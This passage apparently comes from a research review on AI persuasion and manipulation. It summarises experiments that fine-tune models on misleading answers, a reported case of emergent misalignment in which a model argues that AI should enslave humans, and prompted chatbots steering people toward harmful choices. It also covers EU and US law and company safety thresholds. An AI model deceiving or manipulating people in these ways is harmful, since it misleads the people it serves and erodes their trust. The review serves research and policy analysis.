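They then randomly divided 835 American adults into five groups. Everyone read texts on ten political issues, such as whether to keep the penny, and rated their agreement with a claim about each issue before and after reading. Four groups read texts by GPT-4 or one of the three trained models, personalised using details such as the reader's age and politics. The fifth group read "neutral" texts, each a single sentence stating the claim.

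| Source of the texts | Average change in agreement | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence | 0.056 | 0.153 |
| Llama, conspiracy pages | 0.103 | 0.251 |
| Llama, plus persuasive arguments | 0.178 | 0.257 |
| Llama, plus preferences | 0.185 | 0.247 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 | 0.202 |

Dalmiere and colleagues compare two groups using the effect size d, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. For the second stage, d is (0.178 − 0.103)/0.254, or about 0.30. If the changes followed a bell curve, a random reader of the second model's texts would have moved further than a random reader of the first model's about 58% of the time. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval for d runs from about 0.1 to 0.5.

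The third stage added almost nothing (d = 0.03), though the study could have missed a true effect of up to about 0.2. Dalmiere and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned most of what it could from the dataset in the second stage. The ratings are also noisy, and the researchers chose their training settings based on whether another model judged the output coherent, not on how persuasive it was.

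### What the persuasion data added

Training on the dataset's arguments helped the model persuade new readers on issues chosen from a different study. But every trained model went through the conspiracy stage first. Learning to write like a conspiracy website may have made Llama worse at arguing, in which case the second stage partly reversed that decline. Without a test of the persuasion data on an ordinary Llama, the gain of 0.30 doesn't show that the data would make an ordinary model more persuasive.

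This could explain why the results are the opposite of what Hackenburg and colleagues found. In their study, imitating successful dialogues barely helped models that could already argue well, while a reward model built from 56,283 conversations helped considerably.

The effect of training also depended on people's starting opinions. The second model's lead over the first was 0.146 points among readers who initially agreed least with the claims, 0.075 among those in the middle, and 0.019 among those who agreed most. The last group had little room to move further, so a test on sympathetic readers alone would have shown little of the gain.

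In the same analysis, GPT-4 is 0.127 points ahead of the neutral sentence for readers in the middle, and the preference-trained model is 0.121 points behind the second model. Neither figure fits the averages in the table, but both would if someone had swapped the labels of GPT-4 and the preference-trained model.

GPT-4's failure to beat a single sentence is surprising, and it is probably weak evidence about commercial models in general. The ten issues came from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-4 debated people live. When it had personal information about its opponent, its odds of persuading them were 81.2% higher than those of a human debater without such information. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and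 found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. A current commercial model might therefore be more persuasive than this version of Llama, without an outsider having to train it.

Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister their study, and they measured opinions only immediately after reading. They also did not check whether the texts were accurate, so the results concern persuasion and not specifically deception.

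### Models trained to mislead on one subject

Other researchers have trained models on false answers to see whether the dishonesty spreads. In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025) first tried to confine the dishonesty to one subject. They fine-tuned four commercial models on 1,500 questions and answers about geography, history, science, music and films. The 300 answers on one subject were misleading, and the other 1,200 were accurate. The researchers then asked new questions and counted a wrong answer as deceptive if the model had answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning.

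| Model | Deceptive answers, chosen subject | Deceptive answers, other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.8% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.2% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 45.3% | 4.4% |

The false answers mostly stayed within the chosen subject, which would make such a model hard to catch with a few general questions. Vaugrante and colleagues did not test whether people believed the answers, and the models had become unusually terse, which might make users suspicious.

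In a second experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on just 100 misleading trivia answers, none of them toxic, and gave the models 150 provocative prompts. They generated ten replies to each prompt and kept the most toxic one, as scored from 0 to 1 by a Google classifier that estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic. The average score of the kept replies rose from 0.18 to 0.26 for GPT-4o and from 0.20 to 0.32 for Gemini. When asked to comment on the importance of feminism, the fine-tuned Gemini replied that men are superior to women.

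The experiment lacks an important comparison, a model fine-tuned on 100 accurate answers. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) reports that even a little fine-tuning on harmless data can change how toxic a model is, and *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes similar damage to safety in general. Short replies may also have raised the scores, because the classifier read the prompt and reply together, and the provocative prompt makes up more of the text when the reply is only one line. Some of the increase could therefore have happened without any false answers.

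The 2026 journal version, *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Covert Deception Attacks*, more cautiously describes the spread as happening often.

The researchers also tried simply telling models to deceive. Llama 3.3 70B gave a false answer about 98% of the time but rarely kept up the deception when asked a follow-up question. GPT-4o complied only about half the time, but when it deceived again, its second answer was usually consistent with the first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet either refused or told the user it was being deceptive.

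### Wrong advice and dishonesty under pressure

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues introduced the idea that training a model to misbehave on one narrow task can make it misbehave on others. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. On unrelated tasks, the model then began to act deceptively, give malicious advice and argue that AI should enslave humans.

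Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, tested specifically for dishonesty, using two public benchmarks. In MASK, a model is asked a question plainly, then again in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. For example, a model that knows a product contains harmful substances might have to answer a customer who asks whether the product is safe. DeceptionBench, with about 180 questions, checks whether a model's final answer contradicts its reasoning.

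Unlike Vaugrante and colleagues, they also trained comparison models on correct answers from the same fields. The table shows honesty scores for Qwen2.5 7B on the factual questions in MASK, where higher is better. The model scored 58.8 before fine-tuning.

| Training data | Correct | Subtly wrong | Severely wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 65.7 | 26.6 | 16.8 |
| Finance | 64.2 | 24.1 | 18.3 |
| Medicine | 74.5 | 32.1 | 32.5 |
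| Mathematics | 62.8 | 38.3 | 36.5 |
| Code | 43.1 | 53.3 | 53.3 |

Training on four of the five kinds of wrong answer made the model much less honest, while training on insecure code made it more honest. Results were also mixed on another part of MASK, which asks models to produce disinformation. Qwen scored 98.4 on that part after training on severely wrong medical advice and 85.6 after training on correct advice.

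Hu and colleagues scored answers by whether they matched the model's usual answer or the truth, so a model that has learned to give wrong answers may lose points for being wrong without saying anything it disbelieves. DeceptionBench avoids some of this problem, and its results are weaker. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on severely wrong medical advice instead of correct advice raised its deception rate from 22.2% to 34.5%, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. For Qwen, the rate rose from 17.8% to 22.8%, a difference of about nine answers.

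### How small a share is enough

Hu and colleagues then mixed wrong medical answers into 10,000 ordinary training examples. A share of 1% means about 100 wrong answers.

| Wrong medical answers | Llama, honesty on MASK | Llama, deception rate | Qwen, deception rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training at all | 47.8 | 26.9% | 21.7% |
| 0% | 62.8 | 25.7% | 18.9% |
| 1% | 50.4 | not given | not given |
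| 2% | 43.1 | not given | 22.8% |
| 5% | 44.2 | 21.1% | 25.0% |
| 10% | 39.4 | 26.0% | 26.1% |
| 20% | 33.9 | 23.5% | 26.3% |
| 30% | 35.8 | 30.6% | not given |

The study's best-known claim is that 1% of bad data lowers honesty by more than 20%. This is true of Qwen, whose MASK score fell to 25% below its original level. Llama's score at 1% was slightly above its original level, though about 20% below what it reached with ordinary data alone. Larger shares of bad data lowered Llama's MASK score further, but its deception rate followed no clear pattern. With 180 questions, a rate of 25% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, and most of the differences in the last two columns fall within that margin.

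The bad examples did not consistently lower either model's scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. A developer who ran only those tests would not have noticed the change in honesty.

### Approval from biased simulated users

In their last experiment, Hu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on user approval, much as Williams and colleagues had done. GPT-4o-mini simulated people seeking help from an AI therapist, such as an office worker with a history of alcoholism who wanted to start binge drinking again. Benign users wanted sound advice, while "biased" users wanted encouragement. The users rated their satisfaction, and the researchers trained the model to imitate the 10,000 highest-rated conversations.

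| Biased users | Deception rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 27.9% |
| 10% | 30.5% |
| 20% | 28.8% |
| 50% | 33.5% |
| 100% | 36.5% |

With only 10% of users biased, the model gave about five more deceptive answers out of 180. Hu and colleagues emphasise this increase, but the rate was lower with 20%. On MASK, the model trained with 5% biased users scored 44.9, compared with 47.8 before training. The results suggest that a model becomes somewhat less honest elsewhere when many users reward unhealthy encouragement, but they are too noisy to show that a small minority is enough. This fits the small changes that Williams and colleagues found on standard tests.

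### Records of reactions and text that contains lies

These studies used two kinds of data: records of what people believed or did, and collections of false statements. A model can learn which messages worked only from the records.

| Training | Data | Reactions used |
|---|---|---|
| Dalmiere and colleagues, first stage | Conspiracy web pages | None |
| Dalmiere and colleagues, second stage | Arguments from Anthropic's dataset | None |
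| Dalmiere and colleagues, third stage | Pairs of the same arguments | People's changes of opinion |
| Betley and colleagues | Insecure code | None |
| Vaugrante and colleagues | Misleading answers | None |
| Hu and colleagues, wrong answers | Faulty code, mathematics and advice | None |
| Hu and colleagues, biased users | Therapy conversations | Simulated users' satisfaction |

Anthropic's dataset contains both arguments and people's reactions to them, but the stage that made Llama more persuasive used only the arguments. Any large collection of well-written arguments might have worked as well, and a language model can write one. GPT-4o, for example, wrote the misleading answers that Vaugrante and colleagues used. People's reactions are much harder to replace, but the ratings in Anthropic's dataset added nothing measurable, perhaps because there were too few of them or because the third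 stage used them poorly.

Almost all the evidence of spread comes from training on faulty text, and a little comes from work with simulated users. Dalmiere and colleagues were the only ones here to train on real people's reactions, but they did not test whether their model had become less honest or more toxic.

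## Measuring manipulation with human participants

An experiment that measures only persuasion, like the one by Dalmiere and colleagues, can't show that a model is generally skilled at manipulation. Showing this requires evidence that the model changes people's beliefs or actions, that it does so through manipulation, and that this happens in more than one setting.

### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

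Akbulut and colleagues came closest to testing all of this. They used Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in late 2025, and recruited 10,101 participants across the United Kingdom, the United States and India. In each country, they ran one experiment on public policy, one on finance and one on health.

Participants rated their view on a topic from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and rated their view again. About a third read information cards that argued for one side. The others talked with Gemini for at least five turns. In one version of the conversation, which the table below calls "goal only", Gemini had instructions to pursue a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, without deceiving anyone or inventing information. In the other, it also had instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. Because the cards were one-sided too, the comparison measures the effect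 of talking with Gemini relative to one-sided reading, rather than its total effect.

The researchers counted a belief as flipped if someone who started on the side opposite Gemini's crossed the midpoint. They counted it as strengthened if someone who started neutral or on Gemini's side moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

Participants then made choices that seemed to involve real money. In the policy experiments, they could donate part of a bonus ($3 in the United States) to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they first divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, then decided whether to invest a $1 bonus in the same way. In the health experiments, they could give up some of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement. Participants learned only at the end that the groups, funds and supplements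 were all invented.

These percentages come from the study's counts:

| Outcome | Cards | Gemini, goal only | Gemini, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
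| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini clearly changed beliefs about policy and finance. It had less effect on spending, and only the increase in spending in finance was statistically significant. Even that increase is hard to interpret, because participants invested in whichever strategy they had chosen. Talking with Gemini may have made them more confident without moving them toward its goal.

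### More tactics without more success

The researchers measured propensity only in the policy experiments, by having a language model search Gemini's replies for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. Gemini used at least one tactic in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate and in 8.8% when given only the goal. Yet the two versions flipped almost the same share of beliefs (49% and 46%, respectively). With about 500 people in each group, the study could have missed an advantage of up to 10 percentage points, but the extra tactics evidently didn't make a large difference.

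One likely reason is that ordinary persuasion caused most of the change in belief. The version given only a goal could still choose facts that favoured its side, which isn't one of the eight tactics. Some tactics may also make people less open to persuasion. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while maligning a group and casting doubt on other sources of information were associated with more. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear and guilt when someone was already resisting.

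The counts are uncertain because the judging model was correct on about 95% of clear examples but only 57% of a set of difficult ones.

In finance and health, the instruction to manipulate raised success on three of the four measures of belief. Without tactic counts for those two areas, we can't tell whether using manipulative tactics more often caused the increase. The number of tactics is therefore an unreliable guide to success, but the tactics may still contribute to it.

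### Differences between subjects and countries

Compared with the cards, Gemini did best in finance and worst in health, and Akbulut and colleagues conclude that success in one domain doesn't predict success in another. Part of the difference comes from the cards. The health cards, which imitated focus-group reviews, strengthened 58% of beliefs by themselves, while the finance cards strengthened 17%. The manipulative Gemini strengthened a higher raw percentage of beliefs in health than in finance.

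Gemini may also have behaved differently in health, where participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable, possibly because its safety training made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. The researchers tested only one model, so they couldn't check whether the model that manipulates best in finance would also do so in health.

Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American results differed from each other in 5 of 12. Indian participants were more willing to commit money in the policy and health experiments, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. But these comparisons combine people who talked with Gemini and people who read cards, so they don't show that Gemini manipulates people better in one country than in another. The differences may reflect how people in each country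 generally answer surveys or treat a bonus.

Google DeepMind uses these methods to check its models against an exploratory capability threshold for manipulation. In the company's announcement, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) warns that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

### Steering people towards a worse choice

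In the DeepMind study, switching funds wasn't clearly a mistake, because each fund had its advantages. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, instead gave 233 participants choices with one good option and three harmful ones. In one financial scenario, an imaginary shopper wanted a fitness tracker on a budget. The harmful options were a product that might not exist, one that cost too much, and one with a low price but an expensive subscription. In the emotional scenarios, participants chose how to handle problems such as a conflict with a friend. The harmful options there included avoidance and self-blame.

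Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with GPT-4o. A neutral version tried to help. A manipulative version was told it would earn 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option and none for steering them to the best one. The points were only text in the prompt and weren't used to train the model. A third version also had a list of psychological tactics.

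| Change in preference | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Finance: to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% instead of 28.3% for the neutral version, which would narrow the gap but not close it.)

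As in the policy experiments, adding tactics didn't make the manipulation more successful, but it may have made it easier to notice. In the financial scenarios, 29% of people who talked with the version that had tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% for the version with only a hidden goal. Even so, most people found both versions helpful.

This is stronger evidence of harmful influence than a change of opinion about a policy, and it covers two quite different kinds of decision. But the choices were hypothetical, and people might check more carefully before spending their own money.

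### Model rankings that change with the task

If manipulation were a general skill or tendency, the same models should rank highest in different tasks. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested this with six models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in 13,590 runs. The targets were other AI agents or a scripted buyer, not people. In the first five tasks, models bargained, debated, contributed to a shared fund, sold products and served on a committee.

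The researchers ranked the models on each task and compared the rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean the models ranked in the same order on two tasks, and 0 would mean the two rankings were unrelated. The average correlation across the ten pairs of tasks was 0.055, and four of the correlations were negative. The most manipulative model in the debates was the least manipulative in sales.

With only six models, unrelated rankings will often correlate at 0.4 or −0.4 by chance, so the correlation between any two tasks means little. The tasks also measured different things. A model scored highly in debates by changing jurors' beliefs, which measures efficacy; in sales by giving false or misleading answers, which measures propensity; and with the shared fund by contributing little, which arguably measures selfishness. Some of the disagreement between the rankings therefore comes from the measures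 rather than the models' abilities.

The conditions that affected manipulation also differed. In sales, models misled the buyer more when the product was defective and honest answers would have lost the sale. In bargaining, a penalty for lying had the greatest effect. A test that used only good products or only one penalty could make a model look more honest than it is.

### How well models predict changes of belief

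Most models trained to persuade have so far learned from simulated targets, so their skill at manipulating people depends on how closely those targets resemble people.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conversations, the model had a hidden aim, such as encouraging the person to depend on it or spend more. The researchers scored the conversations with four published methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Of the nine scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with how far people's beliefs moved, and the correlation was 0.14.

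They then showed four models each conversation and the person's initial rating, and asked them to predict the final rating. The predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46. The best model, GPT-4o, had a typical error (root mean square) of 20 points, compared with about 22 for guessing the average change for everyone. Two of the four models overestimated how much people change, contrary to the abstract's conclusion that models underestimate it.

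Even these correlations may overstate how useful the models would be as a source of reward. Someone who starts at 5 out of 100 can't fall much, so the initial rating alone helps predict the result. A reward has to show which of two messages would work better on the same person, and the initial rating doesn't help with that comparison.

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested something closer to this. They took 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. In each pair, the original poster had credited one reply with changing their mind but not the other. Eight models judged each reply separately and were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Posters may have overlooked some good replies, which would make any judge look worse.

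A weak judge can still be useful. Meta's reward model for advertisements did only a little better than guessing, yet training on it raised real clicks. But that model had learned from people's clicks. The judgments of the models that rated the Reddit replies matched one another more closely than they matched people's. These models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and rated replies higher when they stayed close to the original post. Reinforcement learning would push a persuader towards these shared preferences.

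Simulated targets can also be far too easy to persuade. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) compared strong models with a persuader that only repeated that a claim was true or false. Against an ordinary simulated target, this persuader ranked second of six. In one case it moved the target's belief by 89 points out of 100, while GPT-5's arguments moved it by less than one. A model trained on this target could earn high rewards without learning to argue.

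The researchers built a better target that tracks related beliefs and updates them by fixed rules. Repetition was the least effective tactic against it, and a model judging the transcripts rated it about as humanlike as real participants. However, its beliefs matched those of particular people barely better than the ordinary target's did.

Simulating participants can change the persuader's behaviour too. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced human participants with simulated ones, the share of Gemini's replies containing manipulative tactics rose from 30.3% to 64.5%. They could use more aggressive instructions in the simulated tests, which may explain part of the rise.

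Simulated targets can still be useful, since El and Zou's sales pitches won over real people about as often as simulated people. But researchers need to check every success against a simulation on real people.

### Mild harm, short studies and prompted models

Ethics boards don't let researchers cause serious harm, so these experiments used small bonuses, imaginary purchases and everyday questions. Sabour and colleagues also excluded people with mental or physical health conditions, who are among those a manipulative chatbot might hurt most. Williams and colleagues found that a model can learn to single out a vulnerable 2% of users, and an average from healthy volunteers could miss such harm. But people may be easier to sway when little is at stake, so the results could either understate or overstate the risk.

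Researchers also have to tell participants afterwards how they were misled, which protects them but makes it hard to find out how long a false belief would have lasted. *When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan et al., 2026) did follow up 120 people after a week. On its index of persistence, messages that appealed to authority scored 0.61 and neutral messages scored 0.32. This is weak evidence of a lasting effect, because each person had seen several kinds of message and the index comes from a mathematical model of how influence fades.

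The manipulative models in the studies by DeepMind, Sabour and colleagues, and Shen and colleagues were instructed to manipulate people. None had been trained with rewards for succeeding. Such training might teach a model tactics that no prompt would bring out, or tricks that fail on people it didn't encounter in training. Tests of prompted models can't show which is more likely.

### A decisive test of transfer

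The missing experiment would train a model on its success at deceiving people, then compare it with the same model before training, using new people and new tasks. Moore and colleagues list part of this, testing trained persuaders on people, as future work. Wen and colleagues compared a model before and after training, but they tested it on the tasks it had trained on, and its rewards didn't come directly from people. Hackenburg and colleagues used people's reactions, but mostly to choose among replies, and they studied only political issues.

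A decisive version could work as follows:

1. Researchers make three copies of a model and leave one unchanged. They train another on conversations about obscure factual questions, rewarding it when people become more confident in a false answer. The last copy gets the same amount of training but earns its reward when people become more confident in the true answer.
2. They recruit people who took no part in the training, including some from another country.
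3. These people talk with one of the copies about the original kind of question or about something new, such as choosing a fund or a supplement. All copies get the same plain instruction to argue for an option, which is the right one in half of the conversations and the wrong one in the other half.
4. The researchers record false beliefs and paid choices. Raters who don't know which copy wrote the messages look for manipulative tactics.

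If the copy trained to deceive did better only on factual questions, that would mean its tactics transfer to new people but not to new tasks. If it also led more people to choose the wrong fund or supplement, but got no better at arguing for the right one, that would be strong evidence of a general skill at deception. If it improved equally at arguing for right and wrong options, that would point to a general skill at persuasion. If the copy trained on true answers improved just as much at promoting wrong ones, practice at persuading people would be enough to explain the gain.

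The researchers could also point out manipulative tactics to some participants as they appear. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a chatbot with a hidden agenda moved beliefs by 15.3 points on average, but by only 3.3 when the interface disclosed the chatbot's tactics during the conversation. If disclosure removed the trained copy's advantage, that advantage probably depended on people not noticing the tactics. Warnings can also make people distrust sound arguments, so the researchers would need to test the other copies with warnings too.

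The testing stage would be affordable. If the unchanged copy leads 30% of people to a wrong choice and the trained copy leads 40%, detecting the difference takes roughly 350 people per group. Testing three copies on three tasks, with each copy arguing for the wrong option, would take about 3,200 people in total. Detecting a five-point difference would take about 12,400, slightly more than took part in the DeepMind study.

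Training would be the harder part, because it could take tens of thousands of conversations, as Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model did, and here every rewarded conversation would leave someone more confident in a falsehood. An ethics board might accept this if the falsehoods were about trivial facts and the researchers corrected them straight away, but a model trained on trivial facts might not learn the tactics that work when people have more to lose.

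## Laws and company thresholds for manipulative AI

An ethics board can stop a university from training a model on people the model has misled. A company that trains on its customers' clicks usually needs no such approval. Most of the rules it must follow cover what its model does to the public, and very few cover the training itself.

### The European ban on manipulative techniques

The EU's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, prohibits a short list of AI practices outright. One of the bans in *Article 5* covers selling, supplying or using an AI system that meets three conditions:

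1. It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. As a result, people make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
3. That decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the word "purposefully" doesn't excuse a developer who rewarded clicks and got deception by accident, because the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* also recognise that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because those techniques earn reward when people rate its output.

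A company that trains on people's reactions may have produced some of the evidence against itself. If its test records contained a result like Luguri and Strahilevitz's, where a mild dark pattern more than doubled acceptance, they would show that the design changed people's decisions. An authority would still have to show that the design did this by impairing their judgement, since clear, honest messages also change decisions.

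Significant harm is probably the hardest condition to prove. It can be physical, psychological or financial, but the Act sets no minimum sum. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the courts can settle how much harm counts as significant.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It would not clearly protect the users whom Williams and colleagues' chatbot singled out, because the notes on those users described them as gullible or dependent, and the ban lists neither trait. The general ban on manipulation could still apply because the chatbot encouraged drug use.

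The bans took effect on 2 February 2025. According to Inhumain's *EU AI Act Prohibited Practices*, violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities could only impose these fines from August 2025. National market surveillance authorities enforce the bans, but many member states missed the deadline for appointing theirs.

### What the research exemption covers

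The Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* notes that the Commission's guidelines confirm this for systems built solely to study deceptive stimuli, and proposes graded safety levels for such research. Wei and colleagues could therefore train an AI prosecutor in Europe to deceive a simulated juror without breaking the Act.

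However, the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions. It covers a developer who rewards a model for deceiving a simulated shopper, but probably doesn't cover the same training on a live shop's visitors. Live reactions are also the data most likely to teach a model what works on people, so the exemption ends close to the point where the training is likely to become more effective.

The ban also applies to systems that a company uses only in-house. Under the Act, a company puts a system into service when it starts using it for its intended purpose, so a bank that builds a manipulative sales agent for its own call centre is covered even if it never sells the software. The Act doesn't apply to military and national security systems, and DLA Piper (2025) points out that this exception extends to the banned practices.

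### A phishing simulator and an ad-text model

| Condition | Phishing simulator | Ad-text model trained on clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Yes, by design | Only if the text misleads or manipulates |
| Distorted decision | Yes, when someone takes the email for real | Possible |
| Significant harm | Unlikely with a harmless link | Depends on the product |

A commercial phishing simulator can't rely on the research exemption, because its maker sells it and employers use it on their staff. It falls outside the ban mainly because clicking on a simulated phishing email does so little harm. That could change if an employer dismissed people for clicking, although the maker might argue that the employer's policy, not the email, caused the harm. If a criminal used the same model for phishing, that use would meet all three of the ban's conditions and also break ordinary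 fraud law.

Advertising is harder to classify. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the guidelines specifically address personalised ads and don't treat personalisation as manipulative in itself. The Act's preamble treats common advertising practices that comply with other laws in much the same way. An AdLlama-style model that learned to write shorter, clearer text would pose no legal risk, but if it learned to promise that a supplement replaces insulin, both its maker and the advertiser could face serious legal trouble.

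Most misleading advertising falls between these cases. If a false claim leads a million people to overpay by €5 each, the total loss is €5 million, but each person loses little. The Act mentions harm to groups as well as individuals, and it isn't settled whether small losses add up to significant harm. The EU's older directive on unfair commercial practices fits such advertising better, since it prohibits misleading advertising without requiring significant harm. It applies to the finished advertisement, whether a person or a model wrote it.

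### The EU code of practice

A separate part of the AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how they can do this. Every developer that signs it must assess four risks, one of which is harmful manipulation. The others are cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

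The code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It mentions conversations over several turns and influence that people can't reasonably detect. Unlike Article 5, it concerns what a model could do, so a developer has to examine the risk before anyone is harmed. It covers development as well as release. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused. The four categories now appear in company documents such as one developer's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025). xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

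These duties apply to almost none of the models that researchers have trained to deceive, because those models are too small. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token. Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, or about a fourteenth of the threshold.

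Fine-tuning barely changes this total. Under the Commission's guidance, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on its developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Fine-tuning on a few thousand misleading answers uses a tiny fraction of that. An outsider could therefore train a small open model to manipulate people skilfully without taking on any duties under this part of the Act, and Article 5 would apply only once someone supplied or used the resulting model.

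### American action against dark patterns

The main US federal tool is a 1914 law against unfair or deceptive business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent, so a company can't defend a misleading page by saying it chose the page based on an A/B test. A newer law, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, requires online subscription sellers to disclose the terms clearly, get informed consent before charging, and offer a simple way to cancel.

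The largest dark-pattern case relied on both laws. The FTC accused Amazon of enrolling millions of people in Prime subscriptions without their consent and making it hard to cancel, through a process that Amazon staff nicknamed "Iliad". In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. It also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime.

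The violation in such a case is the company's conduct towards customers. If Amazon had trained a model to produce those pages but never published them, the FTC would have had no case. The FTC's remedies can extend to the models themselves, though. Its settlements with the photo app Everalbum in 2021 and the diet company WW in 2022 required the companies to delete models or algorithms built on improperly obtained personal data. The violation in those cases was how the companies got the data, not what the models had learned.

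In 2024 the FTC also tried to hold a toolmaker responsible for deception by its customers. It took action against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce customer reviews with invented details, and the resulting order barred Rytr from selling a review-writing service. In December 2025 the FTC set the order aside, concluding that its complaint had not met the law's requirements and that the order burdened AI innovation. A developer who sells a persuasive model therefore faces less risk of FTC action than a shop that uses the model to mislead customers.

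### Google DeepMind's threshold

AI companies also set their own limits. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, September 2025) announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, meaning a level of ability at which a model could pose a severe risk without extra safeguards. A model reaches this level if someone could use it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm.

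Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) still calls this level exploratory. It measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI. For a model that reaches the level, Google recommends only moderately strong protection against theft of the weights, reasoning that manipulation does its harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. Before releasing such a model, Google would also have to judge the remaining risk acceptable. It may consider whether competitors already offer a similar model with weaker safeguards, so one company's weak safeguards could lead another to accept more risk.

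The release safeguards don't apply to internal use or further development. Google could therefore keep training a model that had crossed the threshold, including on people's reactions, as long as it secured the weights adequately. The April update added a lower warning tier for some other risks, but not for manipulation.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how the company applies the threshold. In a study of 610 people in Britain, 421 talked with a chatbot that was told to persuade them and given manipulative tactics it could use, while 189 read flashcards. The researchers measured changes of opinion and willingness to donate or sign a petition. Both Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the flashcards on most measures, with no significant difference between the two models. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical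 level or come near the alert threshold below it.

With groups of this size, the study could easily have missed a difference of less than about 10 percentage points between the models. Gemini 3 Pro also used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, even when it was instructed only to help simulated users reach a decision. That finding barely affected the verdict, because Google defines the risk as misuse and so relies mainly on how well a model manipulates when told to. A chatbot that manipulates its own users because training rewarded their approval fits this definition poorly.

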